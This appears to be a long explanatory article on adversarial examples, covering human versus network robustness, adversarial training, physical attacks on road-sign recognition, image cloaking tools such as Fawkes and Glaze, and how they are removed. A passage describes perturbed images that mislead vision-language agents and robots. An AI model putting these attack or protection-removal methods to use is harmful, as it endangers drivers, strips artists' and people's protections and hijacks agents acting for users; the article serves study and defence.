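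The comparison is fairer when people and networks both face indirect attacks. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people needed about twice as much perturbation as a second hardened network that had not guided the changes. This advantage is much smaller than the 11 to 19 times in Yuan's results, where the networks were attacked directly. But Yuan's networks were not hardened and the tasks were different, so the type of attack cannot explain the whole difference. In Veerabadran's experiment, the gap between people and ordinary networks was still large under indirect attack, at 85% compared with 52%.

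Even an indirect attack is easier on a network than on a person, because the second network usually has a similar design and similar training pictures to the first, while a person has neither. In a simulation of a far easier case, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the network that served as their model, so they only had to estimate how the two were connected. The ratio of intended to unintended changes was still five times lower than predicted.

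Elsayed and colleagues consider two explanations for why people with plenty of time resist these attacks. Feedback in the brain may make them more robust, or they may be highly vulnerable to perturbations that current networks can't find. The experiments suggest that people have a real advantage against the attacks researchers can compute today, but they don't rule out the second explanation, under which most or even all of that advantage could come from attackers' lack of access to the brain. Such a weakness could have gone unnoticed, because the weaknesses of networks don't show up by accident either. Random noise, for example, caused no errors in the digit networks that Szegedy's team fooled completely with computed perturbations.

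Attacking a person through their answers alone would take far too long. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, used 5,000 queries per photograph, and the network returned exact scores for each one. A person's choices are noisy, and it takes about 2,400 of them to measure a bias to within 2 percentage points. Testing 5,000 candidate changes that precisely would take 12 million answers for one photograph. At five seconds per answer, that is almost two years without a break.

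## Whether networks trained against attacks see as people do

People resist the pixel changes that fool ordinary networks, so a network trained to resist them might see more as people do. The main method is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed photographs while a program keeps recomputing the perturbations to fool the network as it changes.

### A search inside a search

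Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss of a network with weights θ. The inner problem holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each photograph. The outer problem changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. For the dog on the beach, one round goes as follows:

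1. The program attacks the photograph using the network's current weights, commonly with ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.
2. It keeps the label "dog" and computes how the loss on the perturbed photograph would change with each weight.
3. It shifts the weights to lower that loss.
4. It throws the perturbation away, because the altered network has different weaknesses.

Many recent networks use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean photograph plus a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and perturbed copies. A larger penalty makes the network's predictions more stable but less accurate on clean photographs.

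*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. A rough count gives nearly the same figure. An ordinary step runs the network forwards, passes the gradient back through the layers and computes the gradient for the weights, three jobs of similar size. Each attack step needs only the first two, so ten of them take 20 jobs. The final update takes six, because TRADES uses both the original photograph and the attacked copy. The total is 26 jobs, or 8.7 times the usual three.

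### What the network gives up

Hardened networks usually make more mistakes on clean photographs, and a weighted sum shows why. The worst perturbation lowers its score for the correct answer by ε times the total size of the weights. If mᵢ is the average amount by which pixel value i points to the correct class, the average score under attack is the sum of

wᵢmᵢ − ε|wᵢ|

over all the values. With ε = 0.03, a value with an mᵢ of 0.01 costs more than it contributes, so the best weight for it is zero. A value with an mᵢ of 0.2 is still worth using. Training against the attack therefore removes weak clues, including ones that help on clean photographs.

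Many weak clues can together be more accurate than one strong clue. Suppose that one strong clue, with a value of +1 or −1, gives the correct class 95% of the time, and that there are also 10,000 independent weak clues, each averaging 0.03 towards the correct class with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.06 towards the wrong class makes that average wrong 99.9% of the time. A network that has to withstand this attack must rely on the strong clue, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a similar example in 2019 to argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. It is inherent in data like these, but real photographs may contain more strong clues than networks have learned to use.

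Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the actual loss for 186 hardened networks from the RobustBench ranking, which uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network in each category. The last column is the average loss of clean accuracy across all the hardened networks in that category, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. (CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories.)

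| Photographs and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Best ordinary network, clean | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

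The last column is approximate because about half the comparisons use a related architecture. Among exact matches, the average loss is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet comparisons may understate the loss because they use ordinary networks trained with the original recipes rather than later, better ones.

The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is far above the 44% reached by the network from Mądry's team. By late 2020, the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best result of 66%. But progress has slowed, and the newest network in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. The best network still fails on a quarter of the photographs under a change that leaves most of them easy for people to recognise.

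### How much more computing would help

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the remaining gap is just a matter of scale. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵇ/Dᶜ + E(1 + FID)ᵉ.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. FID is a standard measure of how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more training pictures shrink the second, but neither affects the third, so the loss levels off above zero no matter how much computing power the engineers use.

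The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and training pictures. The team used it to train a network on 300 million synthetic pictures. The network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

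That is a billion times more computing than the team's best network needed, so the prediction extends the formula far beyond the data. It applies only to this kind of network and training, so a better method could change the formula's constants, and the team calls for better algorithms and architectures. Since then the best published score has risen by only about one point, to the 75.3% in the table.

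The team also asked a small number of people to label attacked pictures that had fooled its best network. From their answers, it estimated that people would score only about 90% on all the attacked pictures. The other 10%, it says, had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted, as with a perturbed horse that people disagreed about. If the network also failed on all of these, they would account for 10 of the 26 percentage points it lost, more than a third of its mistakes, and 100% would be the wrong target.

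I'd treat the figure for people as rough. Sharif's participants labelled only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly because the pictures are tiny, so a score near 90% could partly reflect the difficulty of recognising them even without an attack. The figure also doesn't measure people's robust accuracy in the sense used for networks, because the attack searched for pictures that would fool the network, not people. The result is interesting because a search aimed at a network changed what people saw. The same budget rarely does this when the target is an ordinary network.

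### Gradients that follow the dog

An ordinary network's gradient with respect to the pixels of the dog photograph looks like noise when displayed as an image. Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of networks trained against attacks tend to follow visible things such as outlines and facial features. The weighted sum partly explains this, since training against attacks removes small weights scattered over many pixels and leaves those on the strongest clues.

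An attack on a hardened network therefore has to change something more visible. As the last section described, such changes alter people's answers and monkeys' neural activity much more than changes computed with ordinary networks do. This is good evidence that hardened networks and people are sensitive to some of the same changes.

But a gradient describes a network's behavior only near one photograph. Two viewers could both respond to a dog's muzzle and still draw the line between dogs and wolves in different places. On images far from any photograph, networks trained against attacks can behave very unlike people. When Salvatore and colleagues started their searches from noise, the images that even the most robust networks classified as a given class were far more varied than photographs of that class.

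### Images that a network can't tell apart

A network can be too sensitive to changes in an image, but it can also be not sensitive enough. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for images that a network treats as the same but people may not. The term "metamer" comes from colour science, where it refers to lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths.

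To make a metamer of the dog photograph, a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations in a chosen layer match those for the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used the same calculation to build their robust training set. If the match is close enough, the later layers receive almost the same input and the network gives the same label. By that layer, the network has discarded whatever differs between the two images. If people discard the same information, they should also see a dog in the metamer.

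Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks were largely unrecognisable to people. Adversarial training made them easier to recognise, but a gap remained. Training networks to stay stable under small pixel changes therefore brought the image differences they ignore somewhat closer to those people ignore, even though the training never measured those differences.

According to Reznik and colleagues, people's ability to recognise one network's metamers closely tracked other networks' ability to do so. Many of the things a network ignores must therefore be peculiar to that network rather than common to machines in general.

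### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

A direct way to compare the category boundaries of networks and people is to find pictures that two networks label differently, known as controversial stimuli, and ask people which label is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When only one network had been trained against attacks, people tended to agree with that network, which supports the idea that such training helps networks see more as people do. When both had been trained against attacks, the pictures often looked like nothing recognizable, so people's answers were little evidence of where their categories begin and end.

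Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, could produce. They used four ImageNet classifiers hardened by training against changes of up to 4/255: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. The most robust network in the ImageNet row of the table above is a modified Swin-L.

For each picture, the team assigned one label to one network and a different label to another, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, 128 for random variation and two for the mixture of the classes. It tried to minimise

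−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, so the program succeeds only when both networks are confident of conflicting answers. It used an evolutionary search that doesn't need gradients, so a network could not escape by hiding its gradient.

The team used eight classes, which allow 56 ordered pairs of labels, and six pairs of networks. It kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of label pair and network pair. Some looked like clear objects and others were hard to describe. Sixty people each judged 168 of the 1,008 pictures without a time limit, so every picture received ten judgements. For each picture, they chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

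| What predicted a person's choice | Which pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Those made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further hardened networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine people | Those targeting each network | 85.0% to 86.8% |

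Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the four networks predicted people's choices on the pictures that targeted it. Uncertainty among the participants doesn't explain this, because the networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time even on pictures where all ten people agreed. When people were certain, the networks matched them 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 93% of the time.

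A finer measure also accounted for how confident people were and how strongly each network preferred one label. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. ResNet-101 (0.10) and ConvNeXt-L (0.15) scored reliably above zero, but the two transformers did not. Any similarity on these pictures was therefore very weak.

### Why the near-chance scores look worse than they are

Testing networks only on pictures where they disagree with each other lowers their scores, even if each network usually agrees with people. Suppose two networks choose between two labels, and each matches people's choices on 90% of ordinary pictures. Both match on 85%, neither matches on 5%, and the networks disagree on the remaining 10%. Each network matches people on half of the pictures where the two disagree, so if an experimenter keeps only those pictures, each score falls from 90% to 50%.

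The same arithmetic fixes the average in this experiment. Each person's choice agrees with exactly one of the two targeted networks, so the four scores had to average about 50%, however much the networks resembled people. The measured average of 50.0% is therefore not evidence about human vision.

The four networks' scores had to average 50%, but one network could have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation from person to person. That network matched the simulated people 85% to 88% of the time on the pictures that targeted it, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. No network stood out in this way when real people made the choices.

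People also had an advantage, because nobody searched for pictures that two people would see differently. The team acknowledges that such a search might expose weaknesses specific to individual people.

The 17 further networks, taken from the top of the RobustBench ranking, make the comparison much fairer. The team used none of them to make or choose the pictures, so the search targeted them no more than it targeted the participants. Their scores ranged from 61% to 73%. On average, they agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did, with a margin of error from 11.9 to 16.0. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share a single machine-like way of responding to the pictures.

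Even this gap may be slightly too large, because networks trained on the same photographs often make the same mistakes. A further network may therefore give the same answer as one of the two the search targeted. Since those two matched people only half the time, this would move the further network's score towards 50%. The team left out networks closely related to the targeted ones, but all 17 still learned to classify ImageNet pictures and to resist similar changes.

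Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer steady on images close to photographs, not to label a generated mixture of a lion and a race car, so the experiment also doesn't show that the training failed at its own task. The comparison included no ordinary networks, so the adversarially trained ones may still have been closer to people than ordinary ones would have been, as they were in the 2020 experiment.

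### Ambiguous pictures that nobody chose for disagreement

Networks and people also differ on pictures that weren't chosen to make them disagree. Xu and colleagues found that no model agreed with people about distorted photographs nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, also found differences between networks and people on images that mix a duck and a rabbit.

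Their image generator works from a text description, which it first turns into a list of numbers. They blended the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, with α as the rabbit's share, from 0.3 to 0.7. They also varied how strictly the generator followed the description, and made 300 pictures in total. People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. For eight classifiers, the team added up the probabilities of the ImageNet labels that belonged to each animal. It then fitted the same curve to both:

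P(rabbit) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(α − m))).

The number m is the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely, and s measures how sharply the answers change near m. If m is 0.4, for example, a picture made with equal parts of both descriptions usually looks like a rabbit.

People's m was closer to 0.5 than that of the classifiers, which were biased towards "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more sharply than people did. Mixtures of an elephant and a rabbit gave a similar result, though the classifiers' biases were smaller. Convolutional networks and transformers behaved similarly, and CORnet, which imitates the primate visual system, was not noticeably more human-like.

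The difference between people and classifiers is more informative than how far either falls from an m of 0.5, because the middle of the blended text need not produce a picture halfway between the animals. That difference could come partly from the labels, since an animal with more ImageNet labels has more chances to be assigned probability. The classifiers' sharper switching is easier to explain, because people's attention wanders and their answers to the same picture vary. The study shows a difference that adversarial training would have to remove, but it didn't test whether such training does so.

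### Learning which pictures are likely

If adversarial training gives no guidance far from photographs, another training goal might. A network could learn which pictures are likely to occur as well as how to label them. The two goals add up to a single one, because the probability of a picture x together with its label y splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

Ordinary classifiers learn only the first part. Chang Ortega and colleagues, whose shape-bias results appear in an earlier section, kept the architecture fixed and varied the weight of the second part from 0 to 1. They compared the networks with people on six tests: shape bias, similarity between image patches, how glossy a surface looks, errors on distorted pictures, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and which image regions matter for recognising the object.

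A mixture matched people best every time. The best weight was about 0.3 for the important regions, about 0.8 for uncertainty, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the others. In an earlier comparison on the gloss test, a network trained to model pictures had done better than one trained to label them. When the networks shared the same architecture, the pure labeller did better than the pure picture model, and a mixture did better than both.

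That the best network was never at either extreme is weak evidence by itself. The team trained 11 networks, two of them at the extremes. If chance decided which was best, it would fall between the extremes nine times out of eleven on each test, and on all six tests about 30% of the time. A network that only models pictures also never learns to label them, so it was bound to do badly on some tests. The stronger evidence is that the best weights mostly cluster near the middle. Still, the mixed networks matched people's errors on distorted pictures less well than large image generators did, perhaps because the generators had trained on far more data.

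Reznik and colleagues suggest trying adversarial training on controversial pictures. In the 2020 experiments, networks that modelled the pictures predicted people's choices better than networks that only labelled them, but only for digits and CIFAR-10 classes.

### Are more human-like networks more secure?

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Blaine Hoak, Kunyang Li and Patrick McDaniel examined whether networks that see more like people are also more robust to attacks. They ran more than a hundred networks through a large set of tests that compare them with human and animal vision, and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack. Average similarity was only weakly related to robustness, but some individual tests predicted robustness much better, particularly those about texture and shape.

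The correlation doesn't show that teaching a network to use shape would protect it, because adversarial training may cause both the robustness and the change in how the network uses texture and shape. Attempts to predict vulnerability from such properties have had mixed results, as an earlier section described.

Among the 17 hardened networks that Reznik and colleagues added, the more robust ones agreed with people no more than the others did. But with so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more could have been distinguished from chance, and all 17 were already fairly robust. A better test would train one architecture several times with budgets from zero upwards, then compare the networks' answers with people's on pictures made using other networks. That would show whether hardening moves the networks' category boundaries towards people's, and whether the benefit stops at some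 budget.

A network could also become more secure by being less like people. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model can reproduce human errors and is not guaranteed to be robust. If Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate is right, a perfect copy of human vision would still give the "wrong" label to about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

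## Perturbations outside the laboratory

Most of the attacks described so far give a network exactly the pixel values that an algorithm computed. Outside the laboratory, those values usually change before they reach the network. A social media site may shrink and compress an uploaded photograph, and a moving car's camera records a road sign from a different distance in every frame. Even small changes can undo a perturbation's effect, but an attacker can allow for them when designing it.

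### Compression, printing and uploading

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 40, strengths of 83 and 91 both become 80, so a perturbation that only changed 83 to 91 disappears. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns. This is a problem for an attacker, because compression is most thorough at removing the fine grain that people are most likely to miss. Resizing also weakens fine grain, because it averages neighbouring pixels whose changes partly cancel. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reported that recompressing a picture could undo small perturbations but not larger ones.

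Printing a picture and photographing the page alters it more. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* with an office printer and a phone, without controlling the light or the camera angle. The table shows how often the classifier gave the photo the correct label, counting only perturbations that had caused an error before printing. The columns give the budget in brightness steps.

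| Attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 61% | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Repeated small steps | 72% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 82% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

The single-step attack survived printing and photography best, although repeated steps are usually more effective on images that stay on a computer. Repeated steps find subtler patterns, which the printer and camera tend to destroy. Each entry comes from at most 102 photographs, so small differences mean little. In separate tests on a computer, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted perturbations, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made with repeated steps.

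In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) uploaded perturbed pictures to real platforms and downloaded them again. Facebook, for example, shrinks very large pictures, applies a filter that nobody outside the company can fully describe, and compresses the result. The table shows how often the downloaded pictures still fooled VGG-19, a convolutional network. Before the upload, every attack had fooled it at least 92% of the time.

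| Attack | Facebook | QQ | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 82% | 46% | 34% |
| PGD | 45% | 8% | 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD, built to survive | 93% | 60% | 64% |
| Carlini-Wagner, built to survive | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its pictures lie just on the wrong side of the boundary and a slight disturbance can move them back across it. The columns don't show which platform is safest, because the team used larger perturbations for QQ and WeChat than for Facebook. The test sets were also small, with 50 pictures for QQ.

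To build perturbations that survive, the team trained a network G to imitate what a platform does to a picture. The attack then raised a mixture of two losses,

λ × L(x + δ, y) + (1 − λ) × L(G(x + δ), y),

so that the picture would fool the classifier both before and after the upload.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Kurakin's printed adversarial images seemed to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which computes one perturbation that works on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. The method produced the first three-dimensional adversarial objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

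A similar search can also make objects easier to recognise. For *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), researchers taped specially computed patches to household objects and photographed them with a phone. A classifier recognised a toy racing car in 83% of poses with the patch and 22% without it.

### Fawkes and face recognition

Some people use perturbations to protect themselves from face recognition. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that alters people's photographs before they are posted online. If a company trains a face-recognition system on the altered photographs, the system should fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones, such as those from a security camera.

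Such systems usually turn a face into a list of numbers, Φ(x), and compare lists. To protect Alice, Fawkes picks another person, T, whose lists are very different from hers. For each photograph x of Alice, it pairs the photograph with one of T's, x_T, and searches for the change δ that minimises

distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), while DSSIM < 0.007.

DSSIM measures visible difference and is based on SSIM. From the altered photographs, the system learns to associate Alice's name with lists like T's. An unaltered photograph of Alice produces her real list, which is closer to somebody else's than to those learned under her name, so the system gives that person's name. This depends on the system including enough other people. In one test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the system to over 99% with more than six.

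Alice doesn't know which network the company uses, so she has to rely on transfer. Shan and colleagues found that perturbations computed with an adversarially trained network transferred much better than ones from an ordinary network. They tested both kinds on commercial services, using 50 photographs of one team member for training and another 32 of the same person for testing. Perturbations from the ordinary network prevented recognition 100% of the time on Microsoft's Azure, 34% on Amazon's Rekognition and never on Face++. Those from the adversarially trained network succeeded every time on all three. This is good evidence that perturbations can affect closed systems, but a test on one face can't show how well they protect people in general.

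Unaltered photographs were a bigger problem than image processing. Blur left protection above 98%, and JPEG compression weakened the protection but damaged normal recognition more. When more than 15% of a person's photographs in the training set were unaltered, however, protection fell below 39%. Few people can control every photograph that friends, employers and newspapers post of them.

### Why the protector is at a disadvantage

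Alice has to choose her perturbation before she posts a photograph, but the company can choose its network years later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes lasting protection impossible. If each year brings a 30% chance (an invented figure) of a new network that the perturbation doesn't fool, the chance that it still works after five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Any steady risk compounds in this way, because the company can keep the old photographs and try every new network on them.

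The team tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities, with one person at a time using the protection. On a network that the tools could fool, the error rate was 55% to 77% for protected people and 8% for others. The team then ran the public tools on other people's photographs and trained the network to give the altered and original versions similar lists. After this, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This training is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the perturbations in published photographs can't be changed to fool the new network.

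A company could also defeat these tools by waiting for newer face-recognition models. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 failed against MagFace, a face-recognition method published the month before. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the team had adapted to faces. Updating the tool doesn't protect photographs that people have already posted. The new version of Fawkes completely fooled one network when used alone, but that network's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs had the old perturbation and half had the new one.

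The original Fawkes did much worse in these tests than in Shan's. This may be partly because Shan's team mostly trained a classifier on the faces, whereas Radiya-Dixit's team looked for the single closest match. But the central argument doesn't depend on which measurement is right. Shan and colleagues also accept that a later method could expose photographs that are safe today.

The order is reversed for someone who wears specially patterned glasses to fool a camera, because the operator has already installed a network. The wearer can adapt the glasses to that network, at least if they can find out how it responds.

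### Glaze, Nightshade and their removal

Artists face a similar problem with image generators, because someone can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning a generator (training an existing model a little further) on the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) perturbs each artwork so that its features resemble those of the same picture in another style. A generator trained on the perturbed artworks should learn the wrong style. Glaze limits the visible change with LPIPS, the network-based measure described earlier. In a survey by its makers, artists judged that Glaze had disrupted the copying more than 92% of the time.

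*Nightshade* (2023) targets concepts instead of styles. For example, an altered picture may look like a dog to people and have a caption about a dog, but its features are closer to those of a cat. If enough such pictures enter the training data, a generator asked for a dog may draw a cat. Nightshade also uses LPIPS to limit visible changes. Its makers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in SDXL, a widely used generator. They hope the risk will encourage companies to license pictures instead of taking them.

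Someone who wants to train a model on protected pictures can try to remove the protection first. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods, such as enlarging the pictures with an upscaling program, were enough. After a user study in which people judged the imitations, the researchers concluded that anyone could easily bypass all the style protections they tested.

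LightShed, from 2025, removes the perturbation more directly. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that it uses a network trained to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the perturbation, δ̂. The program then measures the entropy of δ̂, roughly how varied its values are. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of zero, so a value above some threshold suggests that the picture is protected. Subtracting the reconstruction gives the cleaned picture:

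x_clean = x − δ̂.

A network can detect perturbations from Glaze and ones like Nightshade's because they follow regular patterns that it can learn. Detection alone may not be bad for the artist, because a company that discards every picture it finds to be protected no longer trains on the artist's work. The protection fails when the company can remove the perturbations and use the pictures anyway.

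By 2026, removing these protections no longer required a specialised program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions such as "Denoise this image". Many of these generators add some noise and then rebuild the picture from what they learned about clean images, which tends to remove the perturbation. The method worked on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and protections against face manipulation. People preferred its results to LightShed's on pictures protected with Mist, another tool against style copying. In some tests, the team reported only the best result from eight sets of instructions, so a user who tries just one may do worse.

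More capable generators removed protections better, which further disadvantages the protector. The team also tried to compute perturbations that would survive its own removal method by including the generator in the search, but these failed too.

Coarser patterns may be harder to remove. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) protects photographs against generators that learn a person's face, and puts most of the perturbation into patterns that JPEG compression keeps. The perturbation's structure survived compression at JPEG quality 50, which is strong compression. The perturbation has a PSNR of about 32.7 dB, which means a typical change of about 6 brightness steps. But coarse patterns are also easier to see, and a pattern that survives one kind of processing may not survive another. Pleimling and colleagues found that VINE, a watermark based on coarse patterns, resisted their generators better than others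 did, but a centre crop of only 0.7% destroyed it.

### Illusions as tests for people

Websites use CAPTCHAs, short puzzles meant to let people in and keep programs out. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) found that language models with vision could solve most existing kinds. The models struggled with puzzles that require complex reasoning, but most people also needed a second attempt at those. The researchers therefore built puzzles from visual illusions, and these puzzles deceived the models they tested 100% of the time.

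The models in that study date from early 2025 or earlier, so its result is a poor guide to current ones. In Watanabe's 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusion answer when asked about the physical facts. But those tests used different pictures and questions, so they don't show whether 2026 models still fail these CAPTCHAs.

A model that is deceived every time is also predictable. If a puzzle offers a fixed set of answers, a program could rule out the one the model chooses and guess among the rest. Even a program that passes only 10% of the time gets through after ten attempts on average, unless the website limits how often it can try.

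### Pictures that mislead models that act

A perturbed picture can affect what a vision-language model writes about the rest of its input. This matters more when the model also acts, because its mistake may be a wrong click or message instead of a wrong caption. An agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots takes in whatever pictures a web page contains, including ones placed there by strangers.

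Companies don't publish the weights of their leading models, so an attacker usually computes the perturbation on open models and relies on it transferring to the closed ones. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that its attack had a success rate of 100% against GPT-5 and 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 30% against Claude 4.0. All three models now have successors, to which these figures may not apply.

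Robots can be vulnerable in the same way. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a visible patch that disrupts models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With JPEG compression at quality 75 or higher, the patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time in two of four sets of simulated tasks. At quality 50 or lower, its success fell to between 0% and 12% in three of the sets. A patch designed to withstand compression raised success at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%, so compression still weakened the attack but did not stop it.

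Compression helps less when it also harms the task. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. Mild compression slightly weakened the perturbations, but stronger compression made the detectors worse overall, and they still generally misclassified the perturbed images.

### Road signs and commercial cars

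Laboratory success rates can greatly overstate how well an attack works on a commercial product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models. The attacks use stickers to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a speed limit sign. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it used public networks to compute two versions of each attack. Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the six attack versions. The team drove past each altered sign three times.

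| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best laboratory result never worked. Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks used to compute them.

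The two successful combinations were an important exception to the average. Both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives, so an attacker who knew the car model and could test several stickers in advance might have a reliable attack.

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, even if the team then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign on only 12% of drives (0.9²⁰). The same memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a false sign, because one success is enough. Even with a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, it would succeed on 88% of drives.

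Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had such a memory, and the only car without one resisted every attack. Some perturbations probably didn't transfer to the cars' networks.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so they provide little evidence about driving at night or at higher speeds.

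These were planned tests, and reports of real incidents are much less reliable. Operators rarely publish failures, and journalists are more likely to cover a successful attack than a sticker that did nothing. A driver whose car misses a sign may never learn whether the cause was a perturbation, dirt or an ordinary error. Researchers can't calculate a success rate from reported incidents without knowing how many attempted attacks failed. Wang's team reported the weakness to the manufacturer of the affected car but agreed not to name the model.

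Public use of perturbations is just as hard to assess. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a shop, Adversarial Fashion, that sells clothing meant to make licence-plate readers record junk data, and a group that wears make-up designed to trick face recognition. The group's purpose is to protest against police use of face recognition, so it can succeed even if the cameras still recognise its members.
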